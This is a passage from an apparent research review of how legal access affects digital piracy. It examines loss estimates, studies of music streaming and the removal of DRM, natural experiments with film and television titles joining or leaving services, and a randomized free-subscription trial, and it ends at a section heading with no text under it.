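Multiplying pirated copies by the legal price exaggerates the loss. Van der Ende and colleagues asked pirates what they would have paid for the last item they pirated. Only 21% of those who had pirated a film or television series would have paid the market price or more, compared with 51% for music and 66% for books. If 100 people pirate a €10 film, counting every copy at full price gives a loss of €1,000, but going by these answers only 21 would have bought it, for €210. Scaling up such answers can still overstate the loss, because budgets are limited. In an example from Van der Ende and colleagues, someone who has downloaded 500 books and would pay €100 for the last one would not necessarily pay €50,000 for all of them.

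*Measuring the Value of Digital Piracy* (2023) uses legal prices to value what British households pirated in 2021 at between £3.6 billion and £7.5 billion. Its purpose is to measure what households gained, much as statisticians put a price on unpaid work. Anyone who quotes the figure as lost sales assumes a displacement rate of 1, meaning that each pirated item replaced a legal purchase.

Industry bodies have sponsored many estimates of losses from piracy. A study for the Motion Picture Association put the major American studios' losses in 2005 at $6.1 billion, 38% of it from online piracy (cited in Quintais and Poort, *The Decline of Online Piracy*, 2019). A study for the Audiovisual Anti-Piracy Alliance estimated that European television companies lost €3.21 billion in 2021 (reported in Bournemouth University, *Illegal TV streaming sites cost European economies over three billion euros*,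 2022). An Italian industry survey estimated that piracy cost the country's economy €2.3 billion in 2025 (reported in Pekic, *Italy*, 2026).

Anti-piracy campaigns sometimes commission estimates of what piracy costs. For example, *The Price of Piracy* (Brazzill, McCauley and Oakley, 2026), a report by the consultancy WPI Economics, estimates that illegal streaming costs the UK economy at least £1.35 billion a year. BeStreamWise, an anti-piracy campaign whose backers include Sky, the Premier League, the BBC and the UK Intellectual Property Office, commissioned the report, which recommends, among other things, that the government promote the campaign.

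For *Online Piracy Costs the UK 9,400 Nurses a Year*, an article on the news site TorrentFreak, Van der Sar asked the campaign how WPI had reached its figure. The consultancy used a poll of 2,501 adults, of whom 31% said they had streamed illegally in the previous three months, which corresponds to 16.8 million people. The poll asked these respondents which services they would pay for if piracy became impossible. WPI multiplied the answers by the average price of each service and scaled the result up to the population.

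This method is much better than treating every pirated stream as a lost sale. The estimate works out at about £80 a year per pirate, or £6.70 a month, which is not outlandish. But people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, and WPI did not correct for this. Its definition of piracy was also broad enough to include people who watched a clip of a goal on social media. On the other hand, the poll left out children, and some adults may not have admitted to piracy.

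The estimate of "at least" £1.35 billion also assumes that piracy disappears completely, which no remedy is likely to achieve. In the same poll, 52% of illegal streamers said they would probably carry on, and 34% said they would probably stop, if the government made illegal content harder to find. If only that 34% paid the average amount, broadcasters would gain about £460 million, or £230 million if those viewers spent half of what they had promised. These are rough illustrations, but they are closer to what an enforcement campaign could realistically recover, and £1.35 billion looks more like a maximum than a minimum.

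Calling this a loss to the UK economy is harder to defend. People who don't pay for a subscription save the money or spend it on other things, and that spending also supports jobs and raises tax. Netopia's *Piracy's Billion-Pound Bill* (2026) attributes £700 million of the total, the largest part, to live sport. There is little research to check that figure against, and Danaher and colleagues knew of no rigorous peer-reviewed study of piracy of live broadcasts.

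## Music: streaming and the removal of copy protection

Music arguably provides the strongest evidence of any medium that legal access reduces piracy. Much of that evidence comes from *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015), which examines how illegal downloads and track sales changed as Spotify grew.

### Spotify and illegal downloads

In April 2013 Spotify began publishing weekly streaming figures for its 50 most popular songs in each country. Aguiar and Waldfogel combined these with Nielsen's data on digital song sales and Musicmetric's data on weekly torrent downloads of music by 8,000 artists. The data cover 21 countries from April to December 2013. For the United States alone, they used sales figures from the trade magazine Billboard to continue to March 2015.

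Every 14 extra streams of a song were associated with one extra sale, and the artists people streamed most in a given week were also the ones they pirated most. These patterns are weak evidence of cause and effect, since popular music is streamed, bought and pirated more than other music. Even if hearing a song leads people to buy it, they may buy less of something else, so a service that plays every song may not raise total sales.

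Aguiar and Waldfogel used totals across all songs and treated Spotify's spread as a natural experiment. They reasoned that streaming was growing because it was new, not because music had become more appealing. They tested whether illegal downloading fell further in countries where Spotify was growing faster, using a form of difference-in-differences based on a gradual change rather than a single event. In the raw data, countries with more streaming also had more piracy, partly because some countries are bigger. After the researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them, more streaming was associated with less piracy.

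The researchers worked out from Spotify's payouts that the top 50 songs accounted for about one in 11 of all streams on the service. They used that share to scale up their results and estimated that 47 streams displaced one illegal download. If the scaling is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36 to 67 streams.

The direction of the result is credible, but the figure of 47 is approximate. A court order against a popular pirate site could still distort the estimate if it came just as Spotify was becoming popular in that country. In the United States, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for a steady trend over time. The data also cover only torrents, so anyone who switched from torrents to copying songs from YouTube would appear to have given up piracy.

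### Less piracy, about the same revenue

Streaming also displaced legal sales. Aguiar and Waldfogel's preferred estimate, from the American data, is that 137 streams displaced the sale of one track. Rights holders received about $0.82 per track sold and about $0.007 per stream, so 137 streams earned them about $0.96, slightly more than the $0.82 they lost. That $0.96 already includes plays by former pirates and by people who would otherwise have gone without the song, so those plays are not an additional gain.

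The answer depends heavily on which data the displacement estimate comes from.

| Data | Streams per lost sale | Payment for those streams | Lost sale | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 countries, April–December 2013 | 49 | $0.34 | $0.82 | −$0.48 |
| United States, April 2013–March 2015 | 137 | $0.96 | $0.82 | +$0.14 |

Aguiar and Waldfogel preferred the American figure because it covers a longer period, in which Spotify grew much more. But it has no comparison country, so it could include the effects of anything else that changed American download sales over those two years. The 21-country estimate also has a problem, because the loss of sales disappears when the United States is left out.

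Billboard said the study was wrong because $0.96 is more than $0.82. Waldfogel replied on the economics blog Digitopoly that the two amounts were too close to tell apart. The displacement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 118 to 164 streams per sale. The payment per stream was also uncertain. The cellist Zoe Keating reported receiving only about $0.004.

This calculation also leaves out albums. In the American data, about 1,670 streams displaced one physical album. Those streams would have earned about $11.70 but also displaced 12 track sales worth $10, leaving $1.70, which is unlikely to cover the loss of a CD sale. But CD sales had already been falling for more than a decade, so it is doubtful that streaming caused this loss.

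In the journal version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the combined effect of several streaming services because they could not separate the effects statistically. They lowered their estimate of the average payment to $2.14 per thousand streams, less than a third of the earlier figure. At that rate, 137 streams earn $0.29, and about 380 streams are needed to make up for one lost sale. They still concluded that the gains roughly outweighed the losses, so each stream must have displaced far fewer sales than in the earlier estimate. They dropped the phrase "revenue-neutral" from the abstract.

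On either version, streaming reduced piracy without clearly making the music industry richer. Worldwide revenue over the same years fits this. It was $13.5 billion in both 2013 and 2015, with a slight dip in between, according to the *Global Music Report* (2026) from IFPI, the record industry's international trade body.

Revenue has since more than doubled, to $31.7 billion in 2025, and 837 million people now use subscription accounts. The flat revenue from 2013 to 2015 was probably a temporary stage in the shift from downloads to streaming, since streaming could displace downloads only while people were still buying them. Downloads and other minor digital formats now bring in 2.5% of revenue. Nobody has shown how much of the later growth came from former pirates rather than people who had previously spent little on music. Inflation also accounts for some of the growth. American consumer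 prices have nearly doubled since 1999, so the industry still earns less in real terms than it did then.

### What happened when labels dropped DRM

The first big improvement in legal access to music was the removal of copy protection (DRM) from downloads, and the second was streaming. EMI dropped DRM from its whole catalogue in April 2007, but Sony, Universal and Warner did not follow completely until April 2009.

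Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the two years between EMI's removal of copy protection and the other three labels' as a natural experiment. She compared American sales of EMI's albums with those of the other labels before and after EMI's decision, using 5,864 albums by 634 artists. EMI's digital sales rose by about 10% relative to the others. EMI's relative sales had shown no clear upward trend beforehand, and the rise began before Amazon opened a rival music store that October. EMI's former head of digital operations also remembered an increase of about 10%.

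Most of the gain went to less popular albums. Those that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years gained 30%, and the published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports a 40% gain for low sellers. Zhang found no significant effect on albums that had sold more than a million copies, but that estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about a third to a gain of more than a fifth.

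Zhang's explanation is that people could now share files with friends, who discovered music they hadn't known about. To test this, she looked at older albums that EMI's artists had made for other labels. These albums still had DRM, so they were no more useful to buyers than before, but the less popular ones also sold better. This is good evidence for discovery, although some buyers may also have valued being able to play their files on any device.

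The comparison between labels is weaker than the comparison within EMI's catalogue, because anything else that changed at EMI in those two years could have affected its total sales. More importantly for piracy, Zhang measured only legal sales. She notes that piracy may have increased by even more than sales did. The study is therefore good evidence that DRM lost labels some sales, but it can't confirm that dropping DRM would turn pirates into customers, as the student surveys by Sinha and colleagues suggested.

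### Free and paid streaming

Free streaming can affect piracy differently from a paid subscription. In June 2011 the French service Deezer capped free listening. Aguiar (2015), in *Let the Music Play?*, used the browsing records of 5,000 French internet users to compare those affected by the cap with those who weren't. The cap reduced affected users' visits to legal download sites by up to 2.9% and to pirate download sites by up to 2%, which suggests that unlimited free streaming had been encouraging a little piracy.

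Aguiar argues that free streaming introduced people to songs but didn't let them take the songs with them, so they looked for files instead. A paid subscription that works on a phone removes that reason to pirate. This would reconcile the French result with the fall in torrent downloads that Aguiar and Waldfogel found two years later, when Spotify had both free and paying users. However, the French effects are small, and a visit to a pirate site doesn't necessarily lead to a download.

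Other studies looked at spending rather than piracy. Ivaldi, Nicolle and colleagues review several of them in *Displacement and complementarity in the recorded music industry* (2023). Wlömert and Papies surveyed a large group of music consumers repeatedly and compared the same people before and after they took up streaming. They found that free and paid services both took spending away from older formats, but that the industry's total revenue was unchanged. Aguiar and Waldfogel reached a similar conclusion using a quite different method.

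Studies disagree about how YouTube affects music sales. Hiller studied a 2009 dispute that removed Warner's music from the site for nine months, and found that YouTube strongly reduced album sales. Kretschmer and Peukert studied a similar dispute in Germany and found that having songs on YouTube increased sales revenue by about 20%. Ivaldi and colleagues' data on more than four million products in France from 2014 to 2017 suggest one reason for the disagreement. Streaming a track displaced downloads of that track but also promoted the artist's CDs and vinyl. Their results for the whole market were inconclusive.

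### Why music suits legal access

Music's main advantage is that a subscriber needs only one service. Spotify, Deezer and Apple Music offer largely the same songs, and Ivaldi and colleagues found that every standard subscription in France cost €9.99 a month from 2014 to 2018. In the cost model, a single subscription brings the misfit cost close to zero.

Labels could keep their songs off some streaming services or demand far more for them, but Aguiar and Waldfogel suggest that competition between labels discourages this. A label that accepts a low rate gets its songs played more, even if all the labels would earn more by holding out together. In 2014, for instance, a group of independent labels accepted lower royalties from the internet radio service Pandora in return for having it recommend their artists. Piracy also limits what labels can demand, since a $25 monthly subscription might send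 people back to it. Some artists, such as Taylor Swift, have kept new albums off streaming services for a while to sell them first, but this leaves a smaller gap in the catalog than withholding them permanently.

People also play far more songs than they watch films. Someone who listens to 20 songs a day on a €9.99 monthly subscription plays about 600 a month and pays less than two cents for each. A viewer who pays the same fee and watches 20 films a month pays 50 cents for each. Replaying favours piracy in one respect, because a single pirated file can be played hundreds of times. But a pirate still has to find and store every new song, while a subscriber can play it immediately.

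Finally, music streaming has a large free tier. In early 2015, three quarters of Spotify's 60 million users listened for free with advertisements. The free tier gives people who would never pay for a subscription a legal alternative to piracy, and the advertisements earn some revenue from them. According to IFPI, streaming with advertising brought in 17.1% of recorded music revenue in 2025, compared with 52.4% for subscriptions.

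### How much music piracy is left

The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) tracks piracy using MUSO data on visits to pirate sites. Music piracy fell by 32% between 2017 and 2018, faster than film or television piracy, according to EUIPO figures reported in INPI's *EUIPO report on Online copyright infringement in the EU* (2019). Overall piracy began to rise again after 2020, but EUIPO's *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2023) attributes this mainly to television and publications.

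By 2023, the average internet user in the EU accessed pirated music 0.6 times a month, compared with 5.1 times for television, according to *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026). The total for all types of piracy was 10.2 accesses a month in 2023 and 9.2 in the latest figures. The fall in music piracy has not been entirely steady, since EUIPO (2024) found an increase during 2023.

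Much of the remaining music piracy is stream-ripping, or saving streamed songs as files. It accounted for nearly half of all accesses to pirated music in 2023, according to EUIPO's *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024). IFPI's listener surveys suggest that it has persisted as streaming has grown. In 2019, 23% of all respondents and 34% of those aged 16 to 24 admitted to it, according to The Star's *One-third of all young people use stream ripping to steal music* (2019). In the 2023 survey of over 43,000 people, 26% admitted to stream-ripping, according to TorrentFreak's *Music Piracy Remains a Widespread Problem, Particularly in Emerging Countries*, and 29% said they used some illegal source of music.

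These percentages seem to conflict with EUIPO's 0.6 accesses a month because the surveys count anyone who pirates at all, even rarely, while EUIPO counts visits. The surveys also cover countries outside the EU, and IFPI has an interest in showing that piracy is still a problem.

Most people who rip a song from YouTube could listen to it there legally for free. Ripping gives them a copy that plays offline and without advertisements, which is much of what a paid subscription offers. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those who pirated music said they did it to avoid paying for a streaming subscription. So even in music, where the legal service is excellent, price explains a good deal of piracy, contrary to Newell's view.

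Piracy is far more common in some poorer countries. Piracy Monitor's *IFPI* gives figures from the same survey of 74% in India, 75% in China and 76% in Nigeria. Yet *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (Rechardt, 2025) names Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa as the fastest-growing markets for recorded music, and describes them as "once hardest hit by piracy". The survey suggests that parts of these regions are still hard hit, with figures of 76% in Saudi Arabia and 77% in the United Arab Emirates. Legal music revenue can evidently grow quickly in places where most listeners still pirate.

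## Film and television: what happens when titles enter or leave legal services

Unlike music subscribers, film and television viewers often need to check which service has a title, because studios and networks may license it to a single service, and the deals expire or collapse. When a deal changes, some titles join or leave a legal service while similar ones stay where they were. Researchers have used these changes as natural experiments, and most of their estimates suggest that piracy of a title is 10 to 20% lower when a popular legal service carries it.

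### NBC leaves iTunes and comes back

In August 2007 the American television network NBC fell out with Apple because it wanted to charge different amounts for different programmes, while Apple sold nearly every television episode at the same price. NBC reportedly supplied 40% of the video on iTunes, and on 1 December all of it left the store. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, used the dispute to measure what happens when viewers lose a legal source. Apple had already refused to sell NBC's new season that autumn, so the study covers only older episodes.

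The researchers counted daily downloads through Mininova, then the most popular site for finding BitTorrent files, in the two weeks before and after NBC's episodes left iTunes. They compared these with downloads of older episodes from ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes. Piracy of the two groups had moved closely together before the removal. Afterwards, piracy of NBC's episodes rose by 11.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 19.4%). No such gap appeared on the same dates a year later, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the rise.

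Piracy of comedy and science fiction rose by more than 20%, while piracy of drama barely changed. Whole seasons of older series such as *Saved by the Bell* and *Xena: Warrior Princess* appeared on Mininova for the first time. Viewers did not seem to turn to DVDs instead, since NBC's box sets did no better on Amazon than those of the other networks. NBC therefore had little reason to fear, at least in the short run, that selling episodes on iTunes would hurt its DVD sales on Amazon.

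Piracy rose by more than the legal sales it replaced. NBC had been selling about 23,000 episodes a day on iTunes, but pirated downloads rose by about 48,000 a day. The effort of learning to pirate, which the cost model includes, could explain this. Once former iTunes customers had learned to use BitTorrent, they could download more episodes free and with little effort, so they may have taken more than they used to buy.

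This is plausible, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. The confidence interval for the increase runs from 13,500 to 77,400 downloads a day, so the true increase may have been smaller than the lost sales. The researchers also counted each download of a multi-episode file as one download of every episode in it. Someone who used to buy one episode and now downloaded a 20-episode season to get it would therefore add 20 downloads to the total. This could account for much of the apparent doubling.

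NBC returned to iTunes on 9 September 2008, and piracy of its older episodes fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks. This drop was smaller than the increase after NBC left, which Danaher and colleagues see as further evidence that piracy becomes a habit. If they are right, returning a title to a legal service doesn't fully reverse the increase in piracy caused by withdrawing it.

The evidence for this asymmetry is thin. A 10.2% fall would fully reverse an 11.4% rise, so in percentage terms a 7.7% fall undoes about three quarters of it, although the researchers say the fall in the number of downloads was much smaller. The return also coincided with the new television season, which made piracy of older episodes swing widely from day to day, so the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a tenth. Hulu had also opened to the public that March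 with NBC's programmes, so some former iTunes customers may have been watching there for free, not pirating, when the programmes returned to iTunes.

### Adding titles to Hulu and iTunes

ABC began putting programmes on Hulu on 6 July 2009. Viewers did not have to discover a new service, because Hulu was already well known and carried series from NBC and Fox. In *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2013) compared nine ABC series that joined Hulu with 62 series whose status did not change. They counted Mininova downloads of only the latest five episodes of each series, which were all that Hulu offered, for four weeks before and after ABC's move.

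As the episodes aged, piracy fell by 41% for the nine ABC series added to Hulu and by 23% for the other series. After allowing for differences between episodes, the researchers estimated that joining Hulu reduced piracy by 18%. With only nine series affected, a gap this large would appear by chance about 13% of the time even if Hulu made no difference. Shorter comparison periods gave slightly smaller falls, which would appear by chance somewhat less often. The two groups showed almost no gap on the same dates in 2008.

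The 2020 research review by Danaher and colleagues gives the fall as 25%, but the published version of *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age* reports 18%. The higher figure may come from the unadjusted averages, which imply a relative fall of about 24%. The effect on people who could use Hulu was probably larger than 18%, because Hulu was available only in the United States, while Mininova's download counts included people in other countries.

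Adding films to legal services had a similar effect. *I Want You Back* (Smith, Telang and Zhang, 2019) used data from a major studio that added 1,520 older films to iTunes between April 2011 and April 2012. Monthly piracy of these films fell by 11.8%. The films that people had pirated most beforehand tended to sell more downloads on iTunes, but they did not do better as video on demand. A studio deciding which old films to release could therefore use piracy as a rough guide to which ones people would buy.

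### Losing Netflix

A contract dispute led Epix, an American cable network, to move all its films from Netflix to Hulu. In *Pirate and chill*, Frick, Fletcher and Smith (2023) compared these films with others that stayed on Netflix, and found that Google searches for illegal streams of the Epix films rose 20% relative to searches for the others. The Epix films remained on a legal subscription service, but Hulu had fewer subscribers than Netflix, and people who paid only for Netflix now had to pay another fee to watch them legally.

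The other Netflix study concerns the loss of a whole service. On 6 January 2016 Netflix launched in 130 countries, including Indonesia. Three weeks later Telkom, the state-owned company that ran about 86% of Indonesia's fixed-line connections, blocked it, objecting that Netflix had no permit and carried violent and adult material. In *The Effect of Over-the-Top Media Services on Piracy Search*, Lu, Rajavi and Dinner compared Indonesia with 40 other Asian markets where Netflix launched on the same day and stayed. They measured Google searches that combined one of 302 Netflix titles with a phrase such as "torrent" or "watch free".

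Before the launch, piracy searches in the 40 markets had not moved in parallel with Indonesia's, so a simple average of them was a poor comparison. The researchers instead built a synthetic control, a weighted average of countries chosen to match Indonesia's earlier pattern. Thailand and Palestine made up about four fifths of it, and the Philippines and India supplied the rest. In the five months after the launch, Indonesian piracy searches were 19.7% higher than in this synthetic Indonesia. Actual searches roughly kept to their earlier downward trend, while those in the synthetic Indonesia fell faster.

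To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Lu and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had lost Netflix too. Indonesia's gap was the largest of the 41 when judged against how well the method had fitted each country beforehand. Myanmar and Nepal had larger absolute gaps, even though they kept Netflix. The result is fairly good evidence that losing Netflix increased piracy searches, but the 19.7% estimate is imprecise.

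The gap almost disappeared after iflix, a Malaysian streaming service, entered Indonesia in June 2016. It averaged 3.9% from July 2016 to April 2017, which was not statistically significant. People apparently stopped looking for pirated copies once they had another legal option, which is some evidence against the idea that piracy quickly becomes a lasting habit. But someone who has found a good pirate site can return to it without searching, so searches could fall even if the habit continued.

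The type of title mattered too. Losing Netflix raised piracy searches in Indonesia by about 24% for titles it had licensed from others but only 5% for its own productions. Lu and colleagues suggest that Netflix's publicity for its own series makes some people want to pirate them, and Indonesia missed much of that publicity when it lost the service. Searches rose by about 27% for titles with relatively little dialogue and 10% for those with more. Nearly all the titles were in English, so Netflix was probably a better substitute for piracy when viewers could follow a film without understanding every word. This fits Newell's claim that language is part of good service.

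### Searches and downloads

Downloads measure piracy more directly than searches do, but counts from a single BitTorrent site miss people who stream or use other sites. Searches can cover every kind of piracy, but they include people who never find a pirated copy and miss people who go straight to a site they know. Searches containing words such as "download" or "free" may also come from people looking for a legal offer. This matters particularly when a title has just left a service, because viewers may search only to find out where it went.

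Lu and colleagues checked their measure, piracy searches, against MUSO's counts of visits to pirate film and television sites from 2017 to 2019. Across the 41 countries, searches and visits had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Part of this correlation arises because large countries have more of both. Within Indonesia the correlation was 0.59, so searches accounted for only about a third of the variation in visits.

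The Indonesian sample was also small. The researchers found about 16,000 piracy searches a month across all their titles, in a country with 53 million internet users. Their search phrases were in English, so they probably missed most Indonesians looking for pirated copies.

Piracy Monitor's *Piracy study published in Marketing Science is flawed, out of date* criticizes the study for relying on searches, which measure interest rather than piracy. The trade publication also objects that the data end in 2016, before the pandemic accelerated the growth of streaming and piracy, and before several countries introduced site blocking. It cites an industry association's figure that piracy in Indonesia fell by more than half between 2019 and 2020.

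The criticism of searches is fair. The age of the data is a good reason not to apply the 19.7% figure to the present, but it doesn't make the 2016 estimate wrong. Later site blocking doesn't make it wrong either, because it could not have affected searches in 2016. If blocking did cause the later fall, then enforcement can work too, and Netflix could still have had an effect.

### Is there a ceiling on what legal access can do?

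The last column of the table shows how much lower piracy was with a title on a legal service than it would have been without it, so that studies of titles leaving services can be compared with studies of titles joining them. For example, if piracy rises from 100 to 120 when a title leaves, having the title there kept piracy about 17% lower than it would otherwise have been.

| Event | Comparison group | Measure | Change in piracy | Reduction when the titles are on the service |
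|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC leaves iTunes, 2007 | Other networks' episodes | BitTorrent downloads | +11.4% | 10% |
| NBC returns to iTunes, 2008 | Other networks' episodes | BitTorrent downloads | −7.7% (not significant) | 8% |
| ABC joins Hulu, 2009 | Series whose status did not change | BitTorrent downloads | −18% (not significant) | 18% |
| 1,520 older films join iTunes, 2011–12 | Other films | Monthly piracy | −11.8% | 12% |
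| Epix films move from Netflix to Hulu | Films that stayed on Netflix | Google searches | +20% | 17% |
| Telkom blocks Netflix in Indonesia, 2016 | Weighted average of Asian countries | Google searches | +19.7% | 16% |

In their 2020 review, Danaher and colleagues observe that no change in legal availability had reduced piracy by more than 25%, and conclude that rightsholders can achieve only so much by making legal services more appealing. If the Hulu study's own figure is used, the largest reduction is 18%. These effects are modest, and much piracy continues when a legal copy is available. While iTunes sold NBC's older episodes, people pirated roughly 400,000 of them a day through Mininova and bought 23,000, though many of the pirates lived in countries where they could not have bought them.

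But legal access as a whole could reduce piracy by more than 25%. Most of these experiments changed only where people could watch a particular set of titles. They also measured the effect over weeks or months, before most viewers would have reconsidered which services to pay for. If several services each removed a tenth or a fifth of piracy, the total could be much larger than any estimate in the table, though it could be smaller than the sum of the separate effects because the people who are easiest to win over would switch first. A trial that gave households a free subscription tests the effect of a whole catalogue more directly.

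### Splitting titles among services

The Epix result suggests that it matters which service has a title, as well as whether any does. Cuntz and Bergquist (2020), in *Exclusive content and platform competition in Latin America*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, examined this with data from 17 services in Brazil between May 2015 and January 2019. They followed Google searches for a film's title plus "torrent" from a year before the film first appeared online to a year after. They left out words such as "download" because people also use them to find legal copies.

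In the preferred estimate, piracy searches for a film fell by about 6% a year once it was on a subscription service. The fall was larger for films on several services.

| Subscription services carrying the film | Estimated change in yearly piracy searches |
|---|---|
| One | −6.4% |
| Two | −9.6% |
| Three | −10.9% |
| Four | −13.5% (not significant) |

These figures depend on how the researchers treat missing data. Google reports zero searches whenever the number is below an undisclosed threshold. Cuntz and Bergquist used a model that treats these zeros as low but unknown numbers. A simpler model that treats them as actual zeros gives an overall reduction of only 2%, though the effect still grows with the number of services.

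Popular films are more likely to appear on several services, and people search for them more. Cuntz and Bergquist argue that this makes their estimates too low. The attention a release attracts may explain why piracy searches rose in the first weeks after a film's release online.

When more services carry a film, fewer households have to pay a new fee to watch it legally. Suppose that out of 100 households, 40 subscribe only to service A, 30 only to B and 30 to neither. If the film is exclusive to A, 60 households would have to pay a new fee. If both services carry it, only 30 would. Cam Cullen of Sandvine, quoted by Cuntz and Bergquist, predicted that viewers who find it too expensive to pay for every service they want might "subscribe to one or two services and pirate the rest."

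Exclusivity can still be profitable for an individual service. A series that viewers can't get elsewhere attracts subscribers and lets the service charge more, and some of the piracy that results is of other companies' titles. In Brazil, most subscription services were increasing the exclusive share of their catalogues, partly because major studios were withdrawing films from Netflix. Services that rented or sold individual films were reducing theirs.

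Exclusive deals with subscription services may also benefit viewers, since Cuntz and Bergquist found that these deals tended to increase film budgets. Exclusive deals with pay-per-title services tended to reduce them. A rule that forced subscription services to share all their titles might reduce piracy but also leave less money for making films.

Their data end before Disney launched its own streaming service in late 2019, so they describe a less divided market than today's. None of these experiments isolated the effect of a price rise. In the cost model, raising one service's fee by $10 has the same effect on a viewer as having to add a second $10 service, so price rises should also push some people towards piracy.

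Live sport may suffer most from exclusive deals. A match loses much of its value once it is over, so fans can't easily wait for it to reach a service they already pay for, and few would accept a different team's match as a substitute. But these studies cover films and television series, and the Hulu study excluded live programmes, so their estimates are a poor guide to how sports fans would respond.

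### Release delays

Films also become available in stages. *Windows of Opportunity* (Smith and Telang, 2016) describes a typical schedule in which a film opens in cinemas, reaches DVD and digital stores about three months later, and goes to subscription television channels 9 to 15 months after that. Studios have also tended to release films in the United States before other countries. During each delay, people who don't want to wait can often find a pirated copy.

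*Reel Piracy* (Danaher and Waldfogel, 2016) studied how the delay between a film's American and foreign releases affects its foreign box office. Studios may delay films they expect to do badly abroad, so simply comparing films with long and short delays would be misleading. The study instead tested whether delays reduced revenue more after BitTorrent spread, especially in the most pirated genres. According to a summary by Danaher and colleagues, each week of delay reduced a film's foreign box office by about 1.3%, or about 7% in total for the average film.

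Smith and Telang found a similar pattern for DVDs, using sales of more than 200 titles in seven countries from 2009 to 2011. Sales in a country were 2 to 3% lower for every extra ten days between the appearance of a pirated copy and the release of the legal DVD. They used each film's cinema revenue to adjust for its popularity, and found larger losses in countries with more piracy. This supports piracy as the explanation, since losses caused by fading interest would be less likely to rise with piracy rates.

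Both studies measure lost sales, so their percentages aren't comparable with the reductions in piracy in the table. Other evidence points to smaller losses. McKenzie and Walls's low estimate for Australian cinemas also reflects the delay between American and Australian releases.

Shortening a delay costs less than producing new films or suing pirates, but it still has a cost, because studios use delays to charge keen viewers for a cinema ticket or a new DVD before offering the film more cheaply to everyone else. Danaher and colleagues cite a finding that releasing films digitally before the DVD nearly doubled digital sales in the United States. They also point out that shorter delays make it harder to charge different viewers different prices, so a studio that shortens them because of piracy may still earn less than it would have without piracy.

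## Randomized experiments on legal access and search results

In the natural experiments, particular titles joined or left a service. Godinho de Matos and colleagues instead ran a randomized trial that gave households free access to a whole catalogue.

### Free films for BitTorrent users

The researchers worked with the largest pay-television company in a country they do not name. A tracking firm had logged the internet addresses of people sharing files on BitTorrent in April and May 2014, and an intermediary matched these to the company's customers without revealing their identities. The company randomly selected 18,000 of the matched households that did not subscribe to its Cinema Pack, a $13-a-month package of eight film channels and two series channels. Excluding households that had old set-top boxes unable to record viewing, had opted out of promotions, had left the company, or had used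 neither television nor internet during the trial left 10,225 to analyse.

Half of them received the package free for 45 days from mid-December 2014, as a Christmas present. They could watch anything the channels had broadcast in the previous week, so the package worked much like a streaming service. It carried series such as *House of Cards* and *Fargo* within days of their American premieres, but most of its films had opened in cinemas at least a year earlier.

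Households given the package watched 4.6% more television than the others, or about 12 extra minutes a day. They also downloaded 4.2% less data and uploaded 4.5% less. But they were about as likely to use BitTorrent. Their estimated rate of use was half a percentage point lower, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about two points lower to about one point higher, so the package can't have persuaded many households to give up BitTorrent.

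This test is demanding because it counts only households that disappeared from the BitTorrent logs. A family that went from 20 pirated films to one could still count as unchanged. BitTorrent accounted for 68% of the company's identifiable upload traffic but only 20% of its downloads, so the fall in uploads is probably the better sign that some households pirated a little less.

About 65% of the households that received the gift watched the channels for more than 90 minutes in one sitting, but so did 19% of the comparison group, who had subscribed at their own expense. The gift therefore changed the viewing of only about 46% of households. Its effect on them should be roughly twice the whole group's average of half a percentage point, or about one percentage point, which is still very small.

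### How well the package matched people's tastes

To tell whether the package had the wrong films or piracy cost people too little, the researchers measured catalogue fit. They ran the films that households had shared on BitTorrent between June and November 2014 through a recommendation algorithm of the kind Amazon uses. For each film a household had pirated, the algorithm recommended others that the film's fans had also pirated. Fit was the share of a household's recommended films that the package included, so if the package had 15 of 150 recommended films, the fit was 10%.

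The actual average was 10 to 12%, depending on the length of the list. In the researchers' simulations, a catalogue of about the same size (800 titles) chosen to suit these households would have reached 24%, and one as large as Netflix's in the United States about 50%. Even the larger catalogue would miss about half of what people wanted, largely because pirates like new films, which reach subscription services late.

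The gift had a larger effect on households whose tastes it matched. The following estimates come from a straight line the researchers fitted to this relationship.

| Catalogue fit | Change in the share of households using BitTorrent |
|---|---|
| 12% (the package's average) | −1.5 percentage points |
| 50% (a catalogue of Netflix's size) | −8.5 percentage points |
| 100% | −17.7 percentage points |

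The bottom row shows that a perfect fit implies a fall of 18 percentage points in the likelihood of using BitTorrent. This is the source of the trial's best-known result, which is stated as an 18% lower likelihood. About three quarters of the comparison group used BitTorrent during the trial, so the proportional fall would be nearer a quarter. Among households that watched the package because it was free, the estimated fall at perfect fit was 34 to 38 percentage points.

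These figures are extrapolations, because no household had a fit above 54% on the 150-film lists. The published test statistics also imply a wide confidence interval for the 18-point fall, from about 2.5 to 33 points. The researchers randomized the gift but not people's tastes, so households with a high fit may have been easier to persuade for some other reason, such as being more casual pirates.

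Godinho de Matos and colleagues also examined piracy of the titles in the package. They estimated that the gift reduced the chance of a title appearing in the BitTorrent logs by 3.6 percentage points. This resembles the reductions in the natural experiments, but it is weak evidence. About 35% of the titles appeared in each group's logs during the trial, and the estimated fall arises only because the households that later received the gift had pirated more of these titles beforehand. Since the company chose those households at random, the earlier difference was probably chance and might have faded without the gift.

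### The $3.25 estimate

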